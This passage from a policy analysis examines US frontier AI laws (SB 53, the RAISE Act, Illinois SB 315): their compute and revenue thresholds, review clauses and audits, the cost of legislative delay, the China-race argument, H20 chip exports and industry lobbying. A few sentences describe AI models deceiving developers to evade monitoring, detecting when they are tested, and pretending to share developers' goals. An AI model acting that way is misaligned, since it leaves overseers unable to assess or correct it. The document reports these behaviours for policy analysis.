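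A law can also base its requirements on the size of the developer. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares startups most of the paperwork. The California report warned that a threshold based on size alone could miss small companies with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and include big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 excludes those big companies because a developer must also have trained a frontier model, or begun to. Its heaviest duties still don't apply to small developers, though the legislature acknowledged in the bill that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

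Measured capability is the trigger for regulation most closely related to danger, and the European Union's AI Act partly uses it. By default, the act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk. An annex also lets the regulator consider a model's results on benchmarks and other tests, or its reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models that fall below the numerical thresholds.

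California's SB 53 lets large AI developers set their own capability thresholds and decide how to respond when a model reaches them. Each developer must publish how it defines the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it will respond to them. It must then follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary if-then commitments enforceable, but a company could still set a very high threshold and promise very little without breaking the law, as long as it was honest about it.

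Incidents can trigger duties too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act ordinarily gives them 72 hours. Legislators don't need a forecast to write such rules, and the rules place little burden on developers if nothing goes wrong. But most of the incidents on California's list involve someone's death or injury, so the report comes after the harm. The exception, which could serve as a warning, is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside of a test, in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

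### Who can update the thresholds

Any fixed number in an AI law will go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on the California report, considered numerical thresholds especially likely to become obsolete. Better algorithms may allow a company to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the law would not cover it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips will push models well behind the frontier above the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

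California, New York and Illinois all use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and all three require an agency to review the law each year. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is SB 315 as the state senate passed it.

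| Law | Who reviews it | First review | What the review can recommend changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Department of Technology | By 1 January 2027 | The definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2028 | Any part of the law |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The state's emergency management agency, with the attorney general | By 1 January 2029 | Any part of the law |

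These clauses let agencies recommend new thresholds but not adopt them, so each legislature would have to pass another bill to change the 10^26 figure. New York's office has somewhat more freedom because it can write regulations to carry out the law and consider extra reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the definitions.

California's review is the furthest along. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments through its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* until 1 June 2026, and the department's first report is due in less than four weeks. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this, which are also the California report's criteria. It must adopt a federal definition if one exists and suits the law's purposes. The review does not cover the definition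 of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

An agency allowed to change the thresholds could act faster than a legislature. It could also extend the law to more companies without a vote, which would alarm anyone who shares Sacks's fear that disclosure rules will grow into a system of government permission. A legislature could address that concern by limiting how far the agency may move a threshold, or by giving itself time to veto a change.

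Illinois has gone furthest on verification. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and does not have to decide whether the company's thresholds are sensible. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework.

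The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called the Illinois act the only American AI law that requires outside audits. It also described a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large frontier developers. Licensing would give the government some control over the auditors' competence, though the few companies they audit would still pay them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

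### What waiting costs

Suppose that a law takes two years to pass and take effect, and that the time horizon METR measures doubles every six months. Two years contain four doublings, so by the time the law applies, the horizon will have grown by a factor of:

2^(24/6) = 2^4 = 16.

Four doublings in two years would take models from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to about 36 hours, close to a full work week. Models actually reached roughly that length in only about 15 months. Over two years, horizons would grow only about threefold if they doubled every 14 months, but about a hundredfold at the late-2026 pace of a doubling every 3.6 months.

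Real laws have moved at different speeds. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and came into force just under a year later, on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). At one doubling every six months, that is long enough for a fourfold increase. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the act takes effect only in January 2027, about three doublings later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the date when large developers in Illinois must publish their safety frameworks, a year and a half after the state enacted the law.

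A legislature worried about a future danger can wait until the danger arrives before it acts, pass a law whose duties start as soon as it takes effect, or pass one whose duties start only when a model crosses a threshold. To compare these options, suppose today's best model has a time horizon of two hours, models become dangerous at 32 hours (an invented figure), and any law takes two years to pass.

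| | Horizon doubles every 6 months | Horizon doubles every 24 months | Progress stops at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives | In 2 years | In 8 years | Never |
| Wait, then legislate | Law is 2 years late; horizon is 512 hours | Law is 2 years late; horizon is 64 hours | No law and no cost |
| Pass a law with immediate duties | Law arrives just in time | Duties start 6 years early | Duties bring no benefit |
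| Pass a dormant law | Law arrives just in time | Duties start on time, after 6 years of testing | Developers pay only for testing |

Waiting leaves the public unprotected for two years at either pace, but in that time models become 16 times as capable if progress is fast and only twice as capable if it is slow. A legislature could start work at an earlier warning sign, but if progress is fast it would have to start today. Immediate duties are the safest choice if progress is fast and the most wasteful if it stalls. The dormant law is never the worst of the three options, so it is attractive to legislators who cannot tell from GPT-5 or any other release how fast progress is.

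The comparison assumes that the legislature picks the right threshold, which is difficult to do. A long time horizon in programming does not by itself make a model dangerous, and METR's error margins are wide enough that a company could argue for months about whether its model had crossed the threshold.

Developers also need time to prepare after a model crosses the threshold. If they need six months to install stronger security and the horizon doubles every six months, the threshold has to be half the dangerous level, or 16 hours in the example. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold has to be about 10 hours. A buffer large enough in 2025 could therefore be too small a year later, so it would be better for a law to define the buffer in months than as a fixed score.

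Some duties should apply from the start. Officials cannot know that a model is near a threshold unless someone is already testing it, and whistleblower protections are of little use if they take effect after the whistleblower has lost her job. SB 53 mostly imposes fairly cheap duties that apply immediately and produce information.

### How thresholds can fail

A company can evade a threshold by stopping its training run just short of 10^26 operations or by choosing tests that make its model look weak. SB 53 closes some loopholes by counting fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue. It is also risky to let companies decide whether a law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI policy in New York, that such a law may achieve very little because companies conclude that it does not apply.

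Honest tests can also miss a capability. A model that fails may succeed with a better prompt, further training or extra tools, as Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay acknowledges. He recommended giving skilled testers enough time to get the best performance they can. Tests can also overstate a capability, since a model may pass by repeating answers it saw in training. A harder problem is that models can often detect when someone is testing them. The California report warned that this could lead evaluators to underestimate the harm a model would do in use. Lowering the threshold gives some protection against missed capabilities but causes more false alarms. Incident reports provide a partial check because they come from outside the test.

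People may also fail to act when a model crosses the line. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines tripwires that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have now done or nearly done such things, and that companies should pause because nobody knows what protections are adequate. The tripwires may instead have been badly chosen, since models have crossed them without a catastrophe. Karnofsky had warned that many early tests and protections might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Either way, the example favors writing the duty to act into law before a model crosses the line, because a company that has just built a valuable model has a strong incentive to decide that the old threshold was a mistake.

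SB 53's revenue threshold reduces the risk of entrenching established companies, since a startup that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it but does not need a safety framework. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its program. A revenue threshold can still discourage growth, since a company with $490 million in revenue has a reason to delay earning another $20 million that would put it over the limit. The burden would also spread if ordinary models began to exceed the compute threshold and legislators did not update it, so the review clause matters to startups as well as to people worried about safety.

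Thresholds don't constrain developers that ignore them. Karnofsky feared that careful companies would comply while reckless ones moved ahead. He suggested that voluntary commitments include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival outside the agreement was close to building a more capable model. This would protect a careful company from falling behind, but the commitment could lapse when the danger was greatest.

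### How much evidence is enough?

Investors were demanding stronger evidence for AI regulation well before the disappointment over GPT-5. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a Fortune commentary, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (Casado, 2024), that the government should keep to existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk. By this he meant a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Internet worms were an example, because they exposed countries that relied on computers to a new kind of attack. He thought AI's marginal risks were still mostly research questions and hypotheticals.

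Casado's best evidence was a record of false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had sold far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. People had also feared that faked videos would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case of this. He added that badly aimed rules can do harm, as when governments weaken security by demanding secret access to encrypted phones, and that regulation might help established companies shut out competitors.

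This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a particular model will cause harm. It is weaker evidence about later models, because some dangers appear only above a certain level of ability. GPT-2 could not have helped anyone make a virus, so its harmlessness is little evidence about models that outscore virologists on virology questions.

The California report also recommended focusing on marginal risk, but defined it more broadly, as any risk beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. A model that made biological attacks ten times as likely would clearly pose a marginal risk under this definition, but Casado could reply that such attacks are an old class of risk and already illegal. SB 53 takes the report's approach when it excludes harm from information that people could find in a similar form without AI.

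Bommasani and colleagues also disagreed with the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They wanted legislators to also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research and oil companies had known about climate risks from internal work, so the public was waiting for evidence that these industries already had. The researchers did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and some commenters on the draft report objected that AI companies publish much more about their products' dangers. The comparison is still relevant to Casado's proposal, because if developers hold most of the evidence and have no duty to share it, they can decide how long everyone else must wait for it.

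Casado did not say what evidence would be enough, and without such a standard, a demand for evidence can become a permanent excuse for delay. He could have asked for a trial like Karnofsky's ideal experiment. One group of amateurs would attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with help from an AI model, while a control group used only search engines and textbooks. The difference between their success rates would directly measure marginal risk. A legislature could write the trial and a threshold into a dormant law, and a skeptic who expected no difference would have little to lose by supporting it.

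## Can AI be slowing down while a race with China is urgent?

Sacks called AGI overhyped in an August 2025 post, and in the same post he wrote that competition among American companies "helps America win the AI race". The two claims are compatible if the race is for customers, because that race could be urgent even if no world-changing machine was coming. But officials also used the race as a reason to reject safety rules, and that argument often assumes a different kind of race.

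### Three meanings of "race"

In a race to superintelligence, the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage over the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness compared this advantage to the one a US-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had better weapons and defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 292 people while Iraq lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

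Ideas like his influenced the Biden administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials and their advisers came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would make whoever built it first dominant. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first.

A race for military and scientific advantage has no such end. Each country tries to have better weapons, intelligence and laboratories than the other, and a lead is valuable for as long as it lasts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was talking about this race when he said that "speed wins" in military AI, which the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that neither country can win for good because weapons technology spreads. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the example of the American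 monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years.

In a race for market share, countries compete to sell chips, models and applications to the rest of the world. Both countries can do well, and one that loses sales one year can win them back the next.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mixed these meanings. It predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, but it also compared the AI race to the space race, which had an end point, the Moon landing.

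### The race Krishnan meant

In an interview with Axios on 17 September 2025, Krishnan measured the race with China by market share in chips, models and applications. He thought winning it was important for both national security and the economy. He suggested counting the tokens each country's systems process as one possible measure, though Axios pointed out that this would be very difficult for Chinese systems.

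Krishnan could call the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" and still think the race with China was urgent, because wanting a larger share of a growing market doesn't require believing in AGI.

Other members of the administration described a race that would end with a winner. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused to deal with safety, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. President Trump said "there's only going to be one winner" when he signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Sacks had welcomed the fact that there was no single winner among companies. One country could still win if all the strong companies were American, but Sacks himself said that some of the strong models were Chinese.

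### Why slower progress could make exports urgent

Krishnan's position is stronger with a few steps filled in. If no sudden leap is coming, models from different countries will remain fairly similar, and no single model will decide the race. Buyers will then choose by price, convenience and what they already use. A government that builds its data centers around American chips and trains its engineers on American software may be reluctant to switch, and its payments help American companies develop their next products. The first few years of sales could therefore matter a great deal, even if the technology improves slowly.

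Slower progress could even add to the urgency. Buyers who expect next year's systems to be only slightly better have little reason to wait, so they may as well sign long contracts now.

Analysts with no stake in defending the administration's policy made similar arguments. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* observed that people who expect sudden breakthroughs want to reach the frontier first, while people who expect gradual progress care more about adapting to AI than about any single breakthrough. According to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), two analysts argued in Foreign Policy that the United States should concentrate on practical uses. They thought Washington and Silicon Valley had become preoccupied with superintelligence while China worked on steady improvement and widespread use, especially in robotics. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated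 Than You Think* judged that the United States might have a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI but was in a much weaker position in using AI throughout the economy and shaping the world's technology.

The weak step is the assumption that early customers will stay. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a model does not become much more useful to each customer as more people use it. Customers can switch when a rival offers something cheaper or better. Axios reported that by July 2026 some companies had begun moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones. If customers leave that easily, an early lead in sales is worth less, and the race for market share is less urgent than Krishnan suggested.

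### Sacks's warning about pessimism

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, Sacks said he feared that the United States could lose the AI race through a "fit of pessimism". Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports that Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. Sacks also criticized a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt data center construction.

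This warning fits a race for adoption well, because people who distrust AI will use it less and a country that stops building data centers will have less computing power to sell. Sacks could worry about either without expecting superintelligence.

Sacks then extended the warning to regulation, saying that the country could lose with "1,200 different AI laws in the states." That many laws must include many kinds, and only a handful could be frontier laws like SB 53. He did not explain how requiring a few wealthy developers to publish safety plans would make Americans more pessimistic.

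Safety regulation might instead help the United States compete. At the same summit where Krishnan gave his interview, Navrina Singh, head of the AI governance company Credo AI, argued that the American effort would falter if businesses and consumers did not trust the country's safety framework. Her company sells governance software, so she has an interest in the claim, but it follows from Sacks's own premise that public confidence affects adoption. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported her remarks and commented that people could use the race with China to support almost any position on AI policy.

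### Would a small delay be decisive?

That September, Krishnan told another audience that the race was one reason the administration did not want California to set the rules for AI. Broadband Breakfast reported that he compared the period to the early days of the internet and feared that heavy rules would stifle innovation, though he accepted a role for government in areas such as testing standards. Senator Ted Cruz went further at the Axios summit, where he put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety.

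The China argument predates the slowdown narrative, and Republicans were not alone in making it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found a common view in both parties that the United States must not lose the race, so no regulation should weaken its position against China. Companies that expected AGI soon also used the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI opposed certain rules on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt American chances in the AGI race.

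Sacks made the argument about delay most directly in June 2026, when he said, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he was objecting to an "FDA for AI", a federal agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He used the same reasoning after the release of China's Kimi K3 the following month.

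A simple example shows when he would be right. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, both countries advance at the same speed, and a new rule holds back each finished American model for a month of safety tests. If the developers work on their next model during the tests, their lead in released models falls from six months to five and stays there. But if the tests also delay research, so that four months of work takes five, American developers advance at 80 percent of their former speed. They lose 2.4 months of their lead each year, and China catches up after two and a half years.

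Sacks therefore had a serious objection to an approval process that took many months or repeatedly interrupted research. The objection is much weaker against a short test, and it hardly applies to SB 53, which does not make developers wait for permission to release a model.

How much a delay matters also depends on the kind of race. In a race for market share, a company that releases a model a month late loses some sales and may have to offer discounts to win customers back. In a military race, a month's delay could be more serious if a war broke out during it, but a rule about public releases need not stop the armed forces from using a model earlier. A one-month delay could cause permanent defeat only in a race to superintelligence, and only if the rival were less than a month behind. Sacks himself estimated that China was six to nine months behind.

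He also kept the same conclusion when his estimate of the US lead changed. In June 2025 he warned against overregulation because Chinese AI was perhaps three to six months behind, according to CIO Dive. The White House later explained that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, as TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reported. A year later he thought the US lead was larger, but still too small to give up a month of it.

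The two claims are only partly in tension. Someone who doubts that AI will suddenly leap ahead can still want to win customers quickly, but cannot easily argue that a brief safety test would make the US lose the whole race. That would mainly happen in a fast takeoff, which Sacks said was not occurring.

### The H20 decisions

The government's decisions about Nvidia's H20 chip are a test of which race it was running. Nvidia designed the H20 for AI developers in China. It is much less powerful than Nvidia's best chips for training models but, as Obsolete noted, very effective at running them. The government would have good reason to block the chip if it feared China would reach superintelligence first, and a reason to allow its sale if it wanted foreign companies to depend on American technology.

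The administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Some accounts connected the reversal to the slowdown narrative. In *Is AI hitting a wall?*, a Financial Times article published after the GPT-5 launch, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) treated Sacks's 9 August post as a sign that opinion in Washington was changing. They wrote that Trump reached a deal to restart H20 sales "soon after". Obsolete described the same sequence.

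| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The administration bans H20 sales to China |
| Mid-July | Nvidia announces that the government has promised to grant licenses |
| 15 July | Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defend the reversal |
| 18 July | A House committee asks the Commerce Department to explain it |
| 6 August | Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets Trump |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
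| 8 August | The Commerce Department starts issuing licenses |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his post |
| 10 August | The Financial Times reports that Nvidia will pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China |
| 11 August | Trump confirms the payment |

GPT-5's reception cannot have caused the reversal, because the decision to resume sales came more than three weeks before GPT-5's release. NVIDIA announced the government's promise of licenses in July, and an official told Reuters, in *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China*, that the department had begun issuing them the day before Sacks wrote his post. The payment, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia, AMD Agree to 15% Chip Revenue Share With US* describes as a condition of the licenses, became public afterwards.

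Officials had explained the policy in terms of market share. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted to take sales from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He said the H20 was about the fourth best chip the United States had.

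Keegan McBride, a researcher at the Tony Blair Institute think tank, called the export drive a significant departure from earlier policy. He suggested to the Financial Times that a deeper cause might have been a changed belief about the chances of a hard, or fast, takeoff.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 hadn't changed anything and was merely the latest talking point for people who had already chosen their policy. "Causation doesn't run backwards in time," he wrote in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. The administration had already agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates, and Sacks had for months been describing the race as one for market share.

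The dates support Mowshowitz, but they do not refute McBride, who was talking about a belief rather than one product. The Wire China also described the Trump administration as more skeptical of AGI than its predecessor. That skepticism may have made officials more willing to export AI in general, but it does not explain the H20 reversal well. The same administration had banned the chip three months earlier, so its skepticism would have had to grow sharply between April and July, and its officials gave commercial reasons for the change.

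The 15 percent payment is harder to reconcile with any theory of the race. Transformer reported that White House technology staff had not reviewed it. Axios noted that the payment took money from the companies the government wanted to help win.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected to the sales themselves. He told the Axios summit that chips might be America's only remaining advantage and that selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". He also argued that the policy was self-defeating because the chips could improve Chinese models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that sales to China slowed Huawei's progress by depriving it of revenue. He stressed that China was not getting America's best chips, or enough of them to matter.

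Krishnan would accept giving Chinese AI developers some immediate help in return for weaker Chinese chipmakers later, which is reasonable in a long commercial contest. But a government that can make that trade-off is not in a race where every month matters. Selling the H20 could reduce the United States' lead in models, just as a safety test could, but officials treated only the test as a threat to winning.

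The policy also struggled to achieve its own goal. By mid-September, Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. The administration nevertheless went further, agreeing in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, subject to security requirements.

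### Applying the same test to supporters of regulation

People who want frontier regulation also hold beliefs that seem to conflict. Many think AGI could arrive soon, want to keep advanced chips from China, and say the United States should not race. If AGI is close and would give its owner enormous power, slowing down at home might let China build it first. Export controls can also look like an attempt to win the race by slowing China down, which seems to conflict with opposing a race.

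Amodei avoids part of the problem because he does not oppose trying to stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* lists him, along with Sam Altman, among those who think democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. He can favor both export controls and domestic rules if the controls gain more time than the rules use up. Suppose controls would put China nine months behind instead of six. American developers could then spend three months on extra safety work and still be six months ahead. But without rules or some other commitment, they might instead use the larger lead to build more powerful models sooner.

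Mowshowitz's views are also consistent. He thinks AGI is probably coming and that export controls are vital, because it matters who owns and uses the computing power, not who makes the chips. He does not want American AI to "rule the world" either, since he doubts that people would remain in control of it. On that view, limiting China's chips reduces the number of dangerous projects, but an American project would still be dangerous.

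*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. It proposes an international agreement that includes China, with safety standards, ways to verify compliance and controls on computing power. Under this agreement, chip controls would enforce a limit on both countries.

Controls that apply only to China are harder to reconcile with that aim. Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether Washington wants to prevent a dangerous race or win one, and they may respond by spending more on their own chips. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like threats to the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not, at least in public, obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that China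 might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. Brookings similarly found Chinese developers more focused on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robotics than on AGI, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder.

If China is not racing, the danger that it will build superintelligence first is a weaker reason for export controls. Advocates could still defend the controls as a way to limit military uses or to keep China from catching up quickly if it changed its mind. But they should not say that China is uninterested in the race when they argue for safety tests, then say that it is months from winning when they argue for export controls. That would be the same mistake as treating AI as an ordinary market when selling chips and as a race with a finish line when opposing safety rules.

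## Did the slowdown narrative change US legislation?

California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws within five months of GPT-5's launch. Both states weakened their bills before enacting them, and if the slowdown narrative affected any legislation, it was most likely through those late changes. But the companies and trade groups that asked for changes gave other reasons, and many had given those reasons before the launch.

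### Reports from Washington

In August 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that Washington was "rapidly deciding that GPT-5 is a failure" and that officials no longer worried about AGI. He quoted Dave Kasten on how widely people there were discussing the model's supposed failure.

Kasten, head of policy at the AI safety group Palisade Research, was describing his own conversations. He wrote that the people asking barely used AI and came to him as a friend who worked on AI policy. He added that some people's employers did not let them use a particular model at work, and that at home they used only the one they had started with. Such people have to rely on headlines to judge whether AI is improving, so his account is believable. It does not show what members of Congress thought, or that anyone changed their position on a bill.

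Transformer's warning that policymakers would adopt the narrative was a forecast, made about a week after the launch. Mowshowitz thought the administration had already chosen its policies and suspected that officials were promoting the narrative because it suited them. The narrative could still have persuaded undecided legislators, but if it did, it should appear in the arguments people made to them.

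### California's SB 53

GPT-5 came out while California's legislators were still rewriting SB 53. The Assembly's privacy committee had already approved the bill 10–0. For a second hearing on 11 September, its staff wrote an analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which lists how legislators had narrowed the bill since that vote:

- They dropped the yearly outside audits that would have begun in 2030.
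- They raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They replaced public disclosure of the risks from models that companies use internally with confidential summaries for the state.

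According to the analysis, the purpose was to "address opposition concerns". The analysis does not mention GPT-5. It calls progress on AI agents rapid and suggests that AGI may not be far away. It describes o3, by then almost five months old, as recently released, so the staff had evidently reused text from earlier in the year. The omission of GPT-5 is therefore weaker evidence that legislators were not asking whether the model's reception undermined the bill. Still, if they had been asking, the staff had a month to add an answer.

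The analysis quotes at length from a letter by three business groups that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet. They wanted more protection for trade secrets, no special whistleblower rules for one industry, and at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also wanted a more flexible deadline for incident reports, which they had already asked for in a letter of 12 July, almost four weeks before GPT-5 was released.

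Their first objection was that SB 53 left out small developers and so "fails to adequately address the very real risks" of those developers' models. This may have been tactical, since a bill that burdened startups would have been easier to defeat, but it is the opposite of arguing that the danger had receded. In the letters the analysis quotes, only Anthropic, a supporter, appealed to the pace of AI, writing that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

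OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August, four days after it released GPT-5. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wanted exemptions for smaller developers and warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, which were unlikely to obey them. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. Lehane did not suggest that AI was slowing down, which would have contradicted OpenAI's advertising of GPT-5 as a significant leap.

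The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate had passed it 37–0 in May, but the two chambers have different members, so the extra opposition is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. His two main reasons in *SB 53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) were the report he had commissioned from AI experts and the lack of a federal framework. The message does not discuss how fast AI was advancing. The press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes him calling AI a technology that "rapidly evolves". The three leaders of the expert group predicted in the same release that "more frontier breakthroughs will occur".

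The final law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining whether it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models' weights from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any major change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law also overrides local rules on frontier models and sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

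California's legislators did not delay the law's start, remove loss of control from its list of dangers, or delete the finding that the frontier was evolving rapidly, as they might have done if they had come to doubt that AI was advancing quickly. Most of what they cut would have been expensive or inconvenient for companies however fast AI advanced. The change to incident reports is harder to interpret, because a legislator who had become less worried about catastrophe might be willing to give up some early warnings.

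### New York's RAISE Act

The campaign against New York's bill began well before GPT-5. In May 2025, several trade groups said in a joint letter, published by the R Street Institute (2025), that they preferred enforcing existing laws against the misuse of AI. On 10 June, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, wrote to legislative leaders that the bill would harm startups and effectively keep frontier open-source models out of the state.

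On 17 June, the trade association NetChoice asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York Senate Bill S6953B (Hedger, 2025). It objected to a patchwork of state laws and to vague standards such as "unreasonable risk". It also compared holding developers liable for misuse to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, and argued that making companies describe potential harms would violate their freedom of speech. CCIA (2025) requested a veto the same day, mainly because of liability and the bill's effect on innovation.

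The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Its Facebook advertisements ran from the start of June to early August, so most or all of them predate any disappointment with GPT-5. In some of them, the group called the RAISE Act bad for startups, and in advertisements on X it warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs.

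The same October article quotes the closest thing to a slowdown argument in the campaign. The trade group Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". The group could have written that because it thought AI had stalled, or because it thought AI was improving quickly but had seen no evidence of serious harm, which was roughly Martin Casado's position in 2024. Chamber of Progress had already signed the joint letter in May, so GPT-5 did not cause its opposition.

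The sponsors' case did not depend on AGI being imminent either. Assembly member Alex Bores said he was responding to AI companies that had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He wanted a minimum standard that would apply even when a company faced pressure to meet a profit target or raise money.

In December, Hochul proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the text of SB 53. Legislators resisted and won back some of what she had cut, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new revenue threshold and lower penalties.

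| | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
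| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | No | Yes | No |

The change of threshold exempted from the law companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. But legislators kept a requirement that safety plans describe "in detail" how a company will handle each risk, and they created a state office to oversee the law.

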